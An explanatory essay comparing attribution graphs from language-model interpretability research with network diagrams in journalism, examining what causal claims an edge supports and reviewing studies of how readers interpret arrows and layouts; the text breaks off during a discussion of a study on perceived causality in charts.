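# Do attribution graphs of language models invite the same over-reading as network diagrams in the news?

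## What counts as reading too much into an edge?

A network diagram shows items as nodes, usually circles or boxes, and the links between some of them as edges, usually lines or arrows. Newspapers use these diagrams to show who knows, owns or pays whom. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, use them to show how a language model arrived at a word. Either kind can lead readers to think that one thing caused another. Whether they are right to think so depends largely on what the diagram's makers required before drawing an edge.

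### Two diagrams

In February 2014 federal prosecutors announced charges against Ronald Calderon, a California state senator, and his brother Thomas. The Los Angeles Times' *California Sen. Ronald S. Calderon, brother charged in FBI probe* (2014) reports that, according to court records, a hospital executive named Drobot described disguising bribes by paying consulting fees to Thomas and by paying the senator's college-age son $30,000 for only a few weeks of work at a summer job. A typical newspaper chart of the case would have a circle for each of these people, another for Drobot's hospital, and lines between them.

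The other diagram comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model finished the acronym with "DAG". Their diagram has the prompt at the bottom, the completion at the top, and boxes with short labels in between. Arrows run from a box for the word "Digital" to a box for saying D in the right position, then to a box labelled "say DAG", and then to the output. "Analytics" and "Group" have similar routes, and other boxes stand for being inside an acronym.

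A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Most layers contain attention, which carries information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Individual MLP units tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to re-express the MLPs' computation in terms of features. These are learned components that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a concept people can name. The "Digital" box is a group of three features that respond to that word in different cases and contexts.

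The acronym drawing is a simplified attribution graph. An attribution graph covers one prompt, and its edges represent the direct contributions that features make to one another inside a stand-in for the model. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic invited anyone to generate these graphs for several openly available models, but cautioned that they "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. A joint project on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, included researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

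### The rule behind the line

An edge may have a direction, marked by an arrowhead, and a weight, a number for how much of something it stands for, such as dollars or the size of a contribution. It also has an edge rule, the condition that must hold before the maker draws it. The diagram usually doesn't show this rule. *Visualizing Thought* (Tversky, 2011) points out that a line connects things on a route map, in a network and in a graph, but means something different in each. Readers need context to tell which meaning applies.

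Lines in the Calderon chart would stand for different kinds of relationship, such as brotherhood, a consulting fee or a summer job. In an attribution graph, every edge represents the same kind of relationship. The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, the open-source program for making the graphs, defines an edge as the direct effect of an active feature, input token or "error node" (a node for whatever the features failed to reproduce) on another feature or a possible output. The published drawings leave out most of the weaker edges.

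Arrows do mean "cause" in the causal graphs that statisticians and philosophers use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow from Y to Z in such a graph means that Y is a direct cause of Z, and a missing arrow means that it is not. "Direct" is relative to the variables in the graph, so adding a variable between Y and Z may make Y an indirect cause. A reader who has learned this convention could easily apply it to any drawing with boxes and arrows.

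In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, so a reader might mistakenly conclude that it hardly matters. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which their method does not explain.

### Correlation, contribution and dependence

The encyclopedia's entry on causal models uses a gas grill as its running example, which is enough to separate three ideas that readers tend to confuse when they see an arrow. A knob sets the gas level, an igniter lights the gas, and the flame cooks the meat. Suppose the gas also hisses louder as the knob is turned up.

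On a gas grill, loud hissing and well-done meat are correlated, so knowing about one changes the odds of the other. The hiss doesn't cook the meat, though, because both the hiss and the cooking result from the gas. The flame makes a causal contribution because its heat goes into the meat. The result also depends counterfactually on the flame, since the meat would have been rare if the flame had been low. An intervention tests for this dependence by setting one thing in a way that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. For example, someone could light kerosene in the grill to fix the flame regardless of the knob and igniter. Muffling the hiss would also be an intervention, but it wouldn't change how the meat cooks.

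Contribution and dependence are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. If the cook adds a second burner, and either burner is hot enough to cook the meat through, both heat the meat, but the cook can shut off either one and still serve it well done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that the philosopher David Lewis thought symmetrical cases like this give no clear verdict on what counts as a cause. The verdict is clearer when one cause acts before another can. In an example from *Causes and Explanations*, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, fire A destroys a house that fire B would otherwise have destroyed. Fire A caused the destruction, even though the house would have been destroyed without it. On Lewis's account, dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

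Ameisen and colleagues often see several mechanisms in a language model working in parallel toward one output. They argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even when the model would produce the same output without it.

None of this requires settling what causation is. *Metaphysics of Causation*, a short survey of the main philosophical accounts, concludes that none of them fully analyzes causation in non-causal terms, but that some still provide usable distinctions, such as between contributing and total causes or between direct and indirect ones.

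### Six claims and a gap

A reader may infer any of six claims from an edge or a path of several edges. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with the conclusion a reader might draw from each kind of diagram.

| Claim | From a line between Drobot and the Calderons | From the arrows leading out of "Digital" |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | They had dealings | "Digital" and "say D" were linked on this prompt |
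| Direction | Money went from Drobot to the family | The signal ran from "Digital" to "say D" |
| Contribution in this case | The money helped win the senator's support | "Digital" added to the input of "say D" |
| Counterfactual dependence | Without the money, no support | Without "Digital", no "DAG" |
| Main explanation | The money was the chief reason for the support | "Digital" was the chief reason for the D |
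| General rule | Money of this kind wins senators' support | The model builds acronyms this way |

The order is approximate. A general rule can hold without applying to a particular case. For example, smoking causes cancer, but that doesn't mean it caused this patient's cancer. An outcome also does not necessarily depend on the largest contribution to it.

Over-reading an edge means drawing a stronger claim from it than its edge rule and the accompanying evidence support. An outsider can check for this by comparing the reader's conclusion with what the maker required before drawing the edge and any other evidence the maker supplied.

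A reader can over-read an edge and still be right. Someone who sees only a bare line from Drobot to the senator's son and concludes "bribe" has over-read the line, but the court records, including Drobot's agreement to plead guilty, support the same conclusion. Readers can also under-read an edge, as when they treat the arrows in an attribution graph as correlations. Correlations come from comparing many cases, whereas these edges are contributions that a program calculates within a single case.

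### One drawing, four rules

Take the drawing A→B→C and change only the rule behind it.

Suppose an arrow means that two people sat on the same board. It shows only that they are connected. Sitting on a board together is symmetrical, so the arrowheads add no information and the maker should have left them off. A path from A to C through B shows even less, because A and B may have shared one board and B and C another, ten years apart. A and C would then be linked only by having both met B.

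In a citation graph, the nodes are articles and an arrow from A to B means that A cites B. The direction is real here, because B does not cite A. But the arrow points the opposite way from what a reader interested in influence will expect, since any idea that passed between the two articles passed from B to A. The citation rule supports inferring a relation and a direction from an edge, but not a contribution, because authors also cite work they disagree with or did not use. If B also cites C, the path from A to C does not show that whoever wrote A ever looked at C.

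An arrow that stands for a payment supports a narrow claim of contribution, because if A paid B, then A added to B's funds. The payment alone cannot establish that A made B more willing to vote a certain way. Nor do arrows from A to B and from B to C establish that A's money reached C, since B may have paid C out of other money, or before A paid B. Dates, amounts and B's bank statements would help, but the rule for drawing an edge doesn't require any of them. Much investigative journalism consists of gathering this kind of additional evidence. In the Calderon case, the summer wages look like a bribe because of Drobot's own account and the few weeks of work, neither of which a line can show.

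Finally, let A, B and C be features in an attribution graph, where an arrow means that one feature added a computed amount to the next one's input. An arrow from A to B then supports claims of relation, direction and contribution, but not dependence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B becomes active when its total input exceeds 3, and that on this prompt A adds 4 and another feature adds 5. A contributed to B's input, but without A that input would fall only from 9 to 5, and B would still be active.

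The edge does support a modest counterfactual, that B's input would have been 4 lower without A if everything else in the stand-in had stayed fixed. But the stand-in may not work the way the original model does, so researchers have to intervene on the original model to claim dependence there. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the acronym. When they suppressed the "Digital" features or the "Analytics" features, activity dropped in a later group labelled "say DA_". A reader who knows about that experiment can say more about those arrows than the edge rule alone allows.

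The two strongest claims need further kinds of evidence. To call A the main explanation of C, a researcher has to compare A with everything else that fed into C, including whatever the published drawing leaves out. To claim a general rule, the researcher has to look at other prompts. When the same team wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", they found no single feature that was active on all twelve. A box labelled "say 'during'" in the graph for one of those prompts would therefore have been a poor guide to the other eleven.

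### Stories and narrativity

Readers usually get from a relation to a main explanation through a story, rather than one claim at a time. The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan distinguishes being a narrative from having narrativity, which she describes as "being able to inspire a narrative response" (quoted in H. Porter Abbott's handbook entry *Narrativity*). Liliana Bounegru and co-authors have applied this idea to network diagrams in journalism.

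In *Narrativity and its modes as culture-transcending analytical categories*, Ryan (2009) treats being a narrative as a matter of degree. She lists eight conditions, including particular characters in a setting, change over time, agents who have a mental life and act on purpose, and events that form a unified causal chain and reach an outcome. When some of these are missing, she calls this "embryonic narrativity". Her main example is a text that introduces characters and a setting but leaves the reader to imagine what happens next.

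That describes the Calderon chart well, since it has characters but no timeline or ending. The acronym graph has an order of steps and a definite outcome, and its arrows do stand for contributions, but it has no characters. Ryan excludes accounts of "atoms" or "the brain" from full narrative for roughly this reason. The graph's labels partly suggest a character, however. "Say DAG" is the researchers' name for features that make the token "DAG" more likely, but it reads like an intention.

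Ryan also describes how people build a story from what they see or read. They pick out separate events and individual participants, put the events in order, interpret some as causing others, and infer motives. In any network diagram, the participants are already picked out. A reader of the news chart still has to supply the order and the causes, whereas a reader of the attribution graph is given an order and a set of contributions. The graph's reader is more likely to add a motive, or to treat one contribution as the reason the model answered as it did. These additions are not over-reading in themselves, because court records or interventions may bear out the resulting story.

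## What stories do network diagrams tell in the news, and what supplies them?

Readers can build a story around a news diagram from the picture, the words printed with it, or both. In *Narrating Networks*, Bounegru, Venturini and colleagues (2018) studied how the two work together. They collected more than 40 pieces of journalism that used networks and analyzed 13 in detail.

Their method, multimodal analysis, treats pictures and words as parts of one message. For each piece, they noted visual cues, such as the size, color and position of the nodes, and interpreted them together with the headline, caption and article. Suppose a chart shows company directors as circles, with a caption explaining that a larger circle means a seat on more boards. One circle is much larger than the rest, and the headline is "The most powerful woman in the city". The circle and caption support the claim that she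 sits on many boards, but the claim about power comes only from the headline.

### Five readings

The analysis produced five kinds of story that readers can find in a news network. One is about the associations around a single person or organization. Online Journalism Blog's *A journalist's introduction to network analysis* (2020), which explains the five readings to reporters, gives networks of personal power as the typical case. It also shows a Wall Street Journal graphic of the business interests of Donald Trump and his children. A chart like this helps readers find out whom someone deals with. But as the guide warns, it can't show that the person is important, because anyone who starts collecting connections from one person will end up with that person in the middle.

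Readers can also search a network for key players, especially people who hold power less visibly. Degree centrality counts a node's edges, closeness centrality depends on how few steps separate a node from all the others, and betweenness centrality picks out nodes that form bridges between groups. These measures can rank people differently. For example, two committees might each have five members who all know one another, and the only link between the committees might be a secretary who knows one member of each. The secretary has only two edges, fewer than anyone else, but lies on the shortest route between all 25 pairs of people from different committees. That makes the secretary well placed to pass on messages or hold them back, but a reporter would have to find out whether the secretary ever did either.

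The guide's example of a bridge is Stannis, a character in *Game of Thrones*. The network links two characters whenever their names appear within 15 words of each other in one of the books, so linked characters may never have met.

A third kind of story concerns alliances and oppositions, which readers infer from clusters of nodes and the gaps between them. The guide mentions a BBC Newsnight report that used a network of online conversations to show how people had clustered by politics, and how far apart the clusters were. Van Geenen, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Staying with the trouble of networks*, describe how some of them built such a map from more than 7.6 million Dutch-language tweets, collected over two weeks in September 2016. An edge meant that one account had retweeted another. For a first look, they kept only accounts with ten or more connections, which left about 42,700 accounts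 and 1.3 million retweets. A layout program then simulated a pull along every edge and a push between all nodes, so that accounts with many retweets among them moved closer together. Another procedure colored the resulting clusters.

Neither program's output could show how the clusters related to politics. The researchers worked that out partly from how users described themselves in their profiles. They also point out that people share posts they disapprove of as well as posts they like. So a reader who takes every edge on such a map as a sign of agreement is over-reading it, though a dense cluster and the profiles together may be decent evidence of a shared political outlook.

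Some diagrams show how associations change over time. One example from the study shows political parties becoming less cooperative. If an edge joins two legislators who often vote the same way, a series of diagrams can show that members of different parties vote together less often, but not why. A reader who blames a particular leader or election must have got that idea elsewhere.

### Hidden ties

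The remaining reading, that the diagram reveals hidden ties, comes closest to a causal story. Readers learn that people or companies with no obvious relationship are connected, and they often suspect that someone hid the connection for a reason.

Bounegru and colleagues' examples include diagrams from three investigations. In one from the Kansas City Star, arrows run outward from a charity. The Los Angeles Times published a color-coded map of the connections around the Calderons, the California political family in the bribery case. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a consortium of investigative journalists, laid out the diagram for its "Proxy Platform" investigation from left to right. That investigation concerned money laundering through shell companies whose official directors stood in for the real owners.

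All three drawings contain cues that would help a reader already looking for a culprit. Arrows suggest that something passed from one party to another, and a left-to-right layout suggests that one event followed another. But the accompanying text supplies the incriminating story, which Bounegru and colleagues judged a reader would be highly unlikely to arrive at from the diagram alone.

This is plausible because the same drawings could illustrate innocent stories if the text were different. Arrows leaving a charity could stand for ordinary grants. A map of a politician's relatives, donors and former employers could accompany a friendly profile of a political family. A row of companies from left to right could be a supply chain for frozen fish. The drawings look like evidence of wrongdoing because they appear with a headline about an investigation, or an article about who paid whom and why.

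These diagrams mostly supply relation and direction, the weakest two of the six claims a reader might take from an edge. The article may supply contribution, dependence or a main explanation, and it can do so legitimately, as when a report on the court records accompanies the Calderon map. But an editor can also put a damning headline over a diagram of innocent connections, and readers cannot tell from the lines that the headline is wrong.

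The study provides limited evidence on whether news diagrams mislead people. The researchers interpreted the diagrams themselves and did not show them to members of the public, so their view of what a reader would conclude without the text is an expert judgment. Testing it would require giving the diagram to some people with the article and to others without it. Thirteen pieces also can't establish how common any of the readings is in journalism as a whole. Four of the five readings are about association: who is near whom, who is central, who sides with whom, and how this changes. The study contains no evidence that network diagrams lead readers to see causes, though it is sometimes tempting to cite it for that claim. If the researchers are right about hidden ties, the diagrams are too vague to convey a causal story on their own.

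### The *Iliad* without its plot

The same four researchers also tried out their ideas on Homer's *Iliad*, in an essay that treats it as a network. Gray (2017) published the opening of the essay in *New Book Chapter*. They argue there that networks are maps as well as tools for calculation, and that people can find their way around one without computing anything, as passengers do with a transit map. In the 1930s, the psychiatrist Jacob Moreno similarly thought that his "sociograms", drawings of the relations within a group, showed an individual's position better than an equation could.

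Venturini's lecture slides, *Visual Network Analysis*, list six stories one can tell from the *Iliad* network, each corresponding to a property of the graph.

| Story | What to look at | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Grand tour | The longest of the shortest paths, or the outer rim | How far the network extends |
| Shortcut | The shortest path between two nodes | How two characters are linked |
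| Camps | Clusters and the holes between them | Who belongs with whom |
| Balance of forces | The size and density of clusters | Which side is larger or more closely knit |
| Crossroads | The most central node | Who is in the middle |
| Bridge | A node that lies between clusters | Who connects the groups |

None of these is the plot of the *Iliad*. In the poem, Agamemnon takes the captive Briseis from Achilles, and Achilles refuses to go on fighting. His friend Patroclus goes into battle in Achilles' armor and dies, which brings Achilles back to kill Hector. Each event leads to the next. A network that joined characters who meet in the poem would include all five, but it would look much the same if Hector had killed Achilles. People who know the poem can "see" the plot in the network, much as newspaper readers can "see" the story in a diagram once they have read the article.

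A network diagram can show more of the story than plain lines do. The American artist Mark Lombardi, who died in 2000, made large pencil drawings of financial and political scandals and called them "narrative structures". He worked from published reports, which he summarized on thousands of index cards. He used different lines for different relationships, such as solid arrows for influence or control and broken ones for flows of money, and he arranged some of the drawings along a timeline. A viewer who knows the code can distinguish a payment from a friendship and sometimes tell which came first. But a solid arrow for "influence" also reflects Lombardi's own judgment of press reports, and the viewer can't see from the arrow how good those reports were.

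### What the drawing hides

Johanna Drucker, a scholar of visual culture, has a more general complaint about charts. In a mailing-list post, *Post #3 After critique and the politics of capta*, Drucker (2016) recalls why she proposed in 2011 to replace the word "data", from the Latin for things given, with "capta", or things taken. Her reason was that somebody has to decide what to count before anyone can draw a chart.

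Anyone who makes a bar chart of the number of men and women in several countries has to decide whether to include recent migrants, which date to use, and whether two categories of gender are enough. The finished bars look equally solid whatever the decisions. Drucker's later book, *Visualization and interpretation*, includes network diagrams among the images that need scrutiny for such decisions.

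People who make network diagrams have even more to decide, because they must choose what counts as an edge as well as which nodes to include. A single lunch and a twenty-year business partnership can be drawn as the same thin line. Some of the journalists whom van Geenen and colleagues spoke to built their databases one kind of connection at a time, adding shared schools and then shared workplaces, and were unsure which connections mattered. One asked whether the important thing was having gone to kindergarten together or being friends on Facebook.

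The media theorist Alexander Galloway thinks the trouble is partly that these pictures look so alike. In *The Interface Effect*, he argues that data have no necessary visual form, so anyone who draws them must invent rules for turning numbers into marks. A visualization, in his view, primarily shows those rules and only secondarily shows the data. He finds the same cloud of hubs and spokes everywhere, even though different rules could produce very different pictures, and he writes that "every map of the Internet looks the same". Viewers come away with a vague impression that information tends to cluster, but learn little about who is connecting to whom.

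He exaggerates, since OCCRP's left-to-right layout and Lombardi's timelines don't look like maps of the internet. But ordinary network diagrams look so similar that a newspaper reader usually has to rely on the text to learn the rule for drawing a line between two nodes.

Galloway's main example, a PowerPoint slide about American military strategy in Afghanistan, also complicates the idea that arrows easily produce causal stories. The New York Times printed the slide on its front page. It has 120 nodes, with labels such as "Insurgents" and "Tribal Governance", and scores of lines and arrows that represent influence. Larger text marks the more important topics, and seven colors mark the themes. Its makers meant many of the arrows causally, unlike the links in most charts of who knows whom, yet hardly anyone could get a story out of it. General Stanley McChrystal joked, "When we understand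 that slide, we'll have won the war". Galloway wonders whether it communicates the strategy or the difficulty of communicating it.

One baffling slide proves little about how people read diagrams in general, and neither Drucker nor Galloway tested any readers. They also mostly criticize diagrams for false certainty and lost detail, not for suggesting false causes. A reader could accept every line in a chart too readily, as Drucker fears, and still think the lines show only who knew whom.

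### A chart that The Sun removed

In at least one well-documented case, a link chart should not have been published in the form it was. In December 2019, five days before a British general election, The Sun's website published an article whose headline said former intelligence officers had placed Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the Labour Party, "at the centre of a hard-left extremist network". The article directed readers to a website called Hijacked Labour, which mapped the supposed network. Morning Star's *Wikipedia pauses edits to senior Sun hack* reports that the site listed many liberal and left-wing journalists, academics and political figures. The article described a "spider's web" of contacts that stretched to "illegal terror organisations".

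The map got even simple relations wrong. Barth's Notes' *IPSO Backs Tom Newton Dunn’s Deleted “Hijacked Labour” Conspiracy Chart Article* (2020), a critical blog post, points out that it included the comedy actor Matt Berry for no apparent reason, as well as someone who had left Labour because of Corbyn. The map also listed Keir Starmer as "Kevin Starmer". The post accepts that Corbyn had some discreditable associations over the years, but calls the website's chains of association "absurdly diffuse".

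A path of two or three acquaintances from Corbyn to an extremist may mean nothing, and so may a path through shared board memberships. Words like "hijacked" and "network" turned such paths into a story about people acting together. Corbyn's place at the center isn't evidence that they did, since a chart of one politician's associates has that politician at the center whatever the associates have done.

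The article was online for only a few hours. *A Note on the Sun's Tom Newton Dunn and a Conspiracy Website* (Barth's Notes, 2019), an earlier post on the same blog, suggests that The Sun removed the article after people on social media noticed that the website cited a neo-Nazi site, Aryan Unity. If so, readers caught the problem by checking the references beside the names, and a chart without references would have been harder to challenge.

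Not everyone accepted the criticism. The press regulator, IPSO, backed the article, according to Barth's Notes' *Former Sun Political Editor Still Being Challenged On Deleted “Hijacked Labour” Story* (2020). The post also records that when a journalist later asked the article's author on Twitter whether it was removed because of its "antisemitic and racist" source, he accused her of repeating "untrue slurs".

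The case shows that a national newspaper can spread a bad chart widely, and that guilt by association is a real hazard for the people named in it. But nobody measured what The Sun's readers concluded from the chart. Its documented faults were wrong names, irrelevant inclusions and disreputable sources. These are faults in the connections the chart drew, and they would be faults even if every reader had taken the lines to mean only "has some connection with".

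### Charts as leads

Investigative journalists who defend link charts mostly defend using them during reporting. Online Journalism Blog recommends network analysis to "generate or check leads", as well as to present a finished story. A reporter might enter thousands of company records into a database and use software to find the shortest path between a minister and a construction firm. If the path runs through a company registered at the minister's home address, the reporter has a lead. The reporter then needs to get the contracts, call the directors and find out whether anything improper happened.

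Many of the journalists in van Geenen and colleagues' research, which ran from 2014 to 2019, used networks to trace links that might be worth investigating. They combined leaks, official disclosures and data from the web, all of it incomplete, and often nobody outside the team saw the result. Paige St. John used networks to identify lines of inquiry in her Pulitzer Prize-winning investigation of Florida's property insurance industry. She did not publish the networks, and the final stories contained little sign of them.

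A chart is useful for this purpose if it suggests enough good questions to justify the time spent on the bad ones, even if it is wrong about causes. If the reporter checks a misleading edge, it wastes only an afternoon.

Journalists seem unsure how much of this value remains once a diagram is published. Bounegru (2019), in *News Devices*, reports meeting "ambivalence" about network analysis while working for a center that trains journalists. Some of the people van Geenen and colleagues spoke to worried about the "general uselessness of network diagrams". They feared proving what they already knew, or showing "spurious" connections they could not substantiate. One said that journalists had spent decades getting readers used to polls and statistics, but that the conventions of network diagrams were unfamiliar and took too long to explain.

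Researchers have had similar worries about giving their own networks to the press. Van Geenen's group shared its work on Dutch Twitter with journalists, who wanted something accessible and newsworthy. The researchers worried that the map would lose its context and that people would treat it as a self-evident picture of society.

The defense of charts as leads is convincing for reporters but harder to apply to readers. Online Journalism Blog notes that published network graphics tend to be exploratory, because they are less intuitive than a bar chart, and that the accompanying story often encourages readers to explore them. Readers who do so are looking for leads, much as the reporter was, but they usually can't get the contracts or telephone the directors, so they depend on the article to explain which lines turned out to matter.

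## What do experiments show about how people read lines, arrows and positions?

Bounegru and her co-authors judged for themselves what a newspaper reader would conclude from a network diagram. Psychologists and visualization researchers have tested actual readers, though mostly on drawings of machines, small office networks and statistical charts of invented data. In these experiments, arrows, layout and prior beliefs all changed what people concluded, but it is harder to tell how often readers over-read.

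### Arrows on a car brake

In *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, Heiser and Tversky (2006) gave psychology students a drawing of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system and asked them to describe it. Of the 67 who completed the task, 33 had a drawing with arrows showing the order in which the system works, and 34 had one without arrows.

Two coders, who did not know which kind of drawing a student had seen, split each description into its smallest statements. They counted "the brake fluid is liquid" as structural because it describes a part, and "the brake fluid travels down the tube" as functional because it describes what happens. Students who saw arrows made an average of 2.24 functional statements and 0.52 structural ones, compared with 1.26 and 1.65 for the other students. Those who saw arrows also used more verbs of motion, action and causation (3.26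 against 1.78) and fewer forms of "to be" (0.84 against 1.87).

The arrows led students to describe a process more than a set of parts. Of the six claims, their descriptions certainly included direction, since fluid that travels down a tube goes one way. It is less clear how often the students claimed a contribution, as in "the fluid pushes the pistons". Heiser and Tversky tried counting statements about motion and causes separately, but learned nothing further because people tend to mix the two when they explain a machine. Nobody asked the students whether the brake would still work without one of its parts, so the experiment provides no evidence about counterfactual dependence.

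The causal descriptions were also correct, since brake fluid does push the pistons and the brake shoes do slow the wheel. The experiment shows that arrows prompt people to look for a process, but not that arrows mislead them. To test whether they mislead, researchers could use arrows on the same drawing to mark the order in which a mechanic cleans the parts, explain this in a caption, and count how many students still describe how the brake works.

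A second experiment reversed the task by having 196 students read a description of one of the machines and draw it. Of the 93 who read a functional description, 62 added arrows to show how the parts moved. Only 16 of the 103 who read a structural description added such arrows. All 16 had high mechanical ability and may have worked out the process from the list of parts.

Together, the two results suggest a shared convention. People draw arrows to show a process, so readers who see arrows have some reason to expect one. A designer who uses arrows to mean "cites" or "owns shares in" goes against that convention.

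### Arrows between labels

A drawing of a brake resembles a brake, which helps people work out what the arrows mean, but a network diagram has only labels. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how people use causal graphs, in which each arrow stands for a cause. One of their graphs linked private tutoring to test scores, partly through sleep and test anxiety.

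In an interview study, 24 people with little or no training in causal inference changed the values of some nodes in a graph, watched how other nodes changed, and answered questions about what caused what. They could also open a plain-text explanation or a story at any time. All 24 used the graph, or the colors and numbers on it, to work out what was connected to what. But the arrows often confused them. "I don't know whether this arrow has a positive or negative effect," one participant said. Twenty used the plain-text explanation to check such details. Seventeen mentioned difficulties such as several paths leading to the same outcome, or the need to hold other variables constant.

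These readers could tell from the arrows which things were related and in which direction, but they needed words to tell whether a contribution raised or lowered the outcome. When paths competed, they often couldn't tell which was the main explanation. If anything, they were reluctant to infer more than the drawing showed. But the study can't show whether people see causes where there are none, because every arrow in it stood for a cause.

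Deng and colleagues also tested whether a story makes people reason worse about a causal graph. They showed 240 people the same graphs, giving half a plain explanation and half a story that conveyed the same facts through fictional characters. The story group answered 91.5% of the causal questions correctly and the plain group 87.9%, which was a statistically significant difference in one analysis but not in the main one. The story group also felt more present in the situation, at 5.77 against 5.22 on a seven-point scale. So a vivid story need not lead to wrong conclusions about causes, at least when researchers have checked it against the causal model beforehand, but nobody does that for the stories readers make up themselves.

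Causal graphs may give readers the wrong idea about which cause matters most. Bae, Helldin and Riveiro (2017), in *Understanding Indirect Causal Relationships in Node-Link Graphs*, studied how people identify a root cause in these graphs. The order of the nodes made little difference, but people may have been swayed by how many links a node had and by how strong or certain those links were. It is sensible to consider strength, but the number of links is a poorer guide to the main explanation, because a node can have many links that hardly affect the outcome while another has one that decides it.

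### Top, center and side by side

In a scatter plot, a dot's position shows its values. *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science* (Bae, Cave and colleagues, 2025) points out that a node's position in a network diagram doesn't directly encode any value. Turning the diagram upside down would leave its edges the same but could change what people conclude from it.

In *Human Perception of Laid-Out Graphs*, Dengler and Cowan showed 46 people a series of networks whose nodes had no meaning and asked what the drawings conveyed. More than 90 percent interpreted them by the same few rules. They took nodes at the top or in the center to have higher status, nodes in symmetrical positions to be equals, and nodes in a row to form a sequence running from left to right or top to bottom. Experienced programmers gave the same interpretations as people who had barely used computers.

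Two drawings showed the same five nodes and edges in different layouts. People interpreted one as two elements "controlling" three others, and the other as five equivalent elements. Control implies a direction, and probably a contribution too. But nobody had told these people what an edge meant, so they had no stated meaning to over-read, and the researchers had asked them to come up with one. The result shows what people guess from the layout alone, which is roughly the position of a newspaper reader who skips the caption.

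Layout affects how people read a network even when they know what the edges mean. McGrath, Blythe and Krackhardt (1997), in *The Effect of Spatial Arrangement on Judgments and Errors in Interpreting Graphs*, drew one social network in five ways and showed three of the drawings to each of 80 graduate students. The students tended to see people nearer the center as more prominent and people close together as members of the same group. They were also more likely to consider someone a bridge between two others if that person's node lay directly between theirs. Their answers should have been the same for every drawing, because the edges were the same.

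*Effects of Sociogram Drawing Conventions and Edge Crossings in Social Network Visualization* (Huang, Hong and Eades, 2007) reports similar habits even among 27 computer science postgraduates who knew network diagrams well but had never worked with social networks. The participants tended to believe that nodes at the top or in the center were more important and that nodes close together belonged to one group.

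All of these mistakes are about relations, either who belongs with whom or who is well connected. A reader can wrongly think someone is important in a network without thinking that person caused anything.

### Guilt by proximity

Rhodes, Harbison and colleagues (2017), in *Influencing Network Graph Perception and Judgment*, measured how much a person's position in a network diagram affects whether others suspect them. They asked online participants to imagine being analysts at a law enforcement agency. Each participant saw 36 diagrams of a small community, each with 104 nodes and with lines between people who were friends, coworkers or otherwise in contact. A black dot marked the person in question, blue dots marked known drug users, and yellow dots marked everyone else. Participants rated how likely they would be to investigate the person, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

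The researchers varied how many of the person's direct contacts were known drug users (none, one or half), the share of known drug users in the whole community (5% or 50%), and whether the blue dots were near the black dot on the page or far away. To separate distance on the page from connection in the network, they gave the nearby blue dots no edge to the person or to any of the person's direct contacts.

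Placing known drug users near a person in the diagram raised that person's suspicion rating by an average of 1.02 points among the 29 participants whose answers counted. A second study, with 185 participants, found an increase of 0.99. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the scale to the suspicious side without adding an edge.

Participants did pay attention to the edges. In the first study, they mentioned the person's direct contacts when explaining their ratings for 85% of the diagrams, and closeness on the page for only 22%. Position made little difference when half of the direct contacts were drug users. It mattered most when few or none were, so a poor layout could do the most harm to people with no links to drug users.

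Readers in this experiment inferred even relation, the weakest of the six claims, where the diagram showed no line. Their mistake was partly excusable, because the researchers did not explain how they had made the diagrams, and common layout programs tend to put closely connected people near one another. Reading closeness as connection is therefore a reasonable habit, but these diagrams were designed so that it would fail. Still, participants could have checked the lines, and the researchers had even highlighted the person's direct contacts.

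The second study replaced the question about investigating with a forecast. Some participants estimated how likely the person was to become a drug user within six months, and others how likely the person was to support a political proposal or catch a disease. Nearby dots raised the estimates in all three cases. Participants could make these forecasts without believing that one person influenced another. For example, someone might expect a drug user's friends to take drugs because similar people become friends. The ratings don't show why participants treated closeness as a sign of what would happen.

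### One network, two stories

The experiment closest to storytelling used a case about a team of 14 auditors, managers and assistants whose company was changing its auditing procedure. McGrath and Blythe showed 133 business students the team's formal hierarchy, then a network of who went to whom for advice. They drew the advice network in two ways, one with the people who had the highest status in the network at the top, and the other with the most central people in the middle.

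Each student saw one drawing for the first team and the other for a "second team", which was really the same team with different names. The students then predicted which team was more likely to succeed in changing its procedure, and explained why.

Only 13 answers described the teams as the same or equal. Among students who preferred the team in the centered drawing, 16 mentioned that its members communicated more, compared with 2 of those who preferred the team in the top-down drawing. Six students who preferred the top-down team thought the formal boss had a key role, and nobody who preferred the centered team did. One student expected the top-down team to change "at a much faster rate" because its connections were simpler.

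The students treated the pattern of advice as something that would help a team succeed, and some named it as the main reason for success. Both are much stronger claims than "this person looks important". The two networks were identical, so any difference the students saw between them came from the layout.

But the researchers had led the students to expect a difference. They told the students that the second team had a different informal network, then asked which team would do better. The students had also just read an article about social networks as a management tool and discussed in class how informal networks can help a manager bring about change. So the idea that advice patterns affect success came from the lesson, while the drawing helped determine which team the students expected to do better. Bounegru and her co-authors similarly concluded that, with news diagrams, the text supplies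 most of the causal story.

### Causes in bar graphs and scatter plots

The best evidence that people see causes where a graphic shows none comes from statistical charts. Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, invented 100 pairs of numbers with a moderately strong correlation (0.6) and presented them as if they were about real topics. The topics were students' grades and how often they eat breakfast; smoking and lung cancer; fitness and spending on sporting events; and Internet Explorer use and homicide. Each of the 136 participants saw one topic as a bar graph, one as a line graph, one as a scatter plot and one as plain text.

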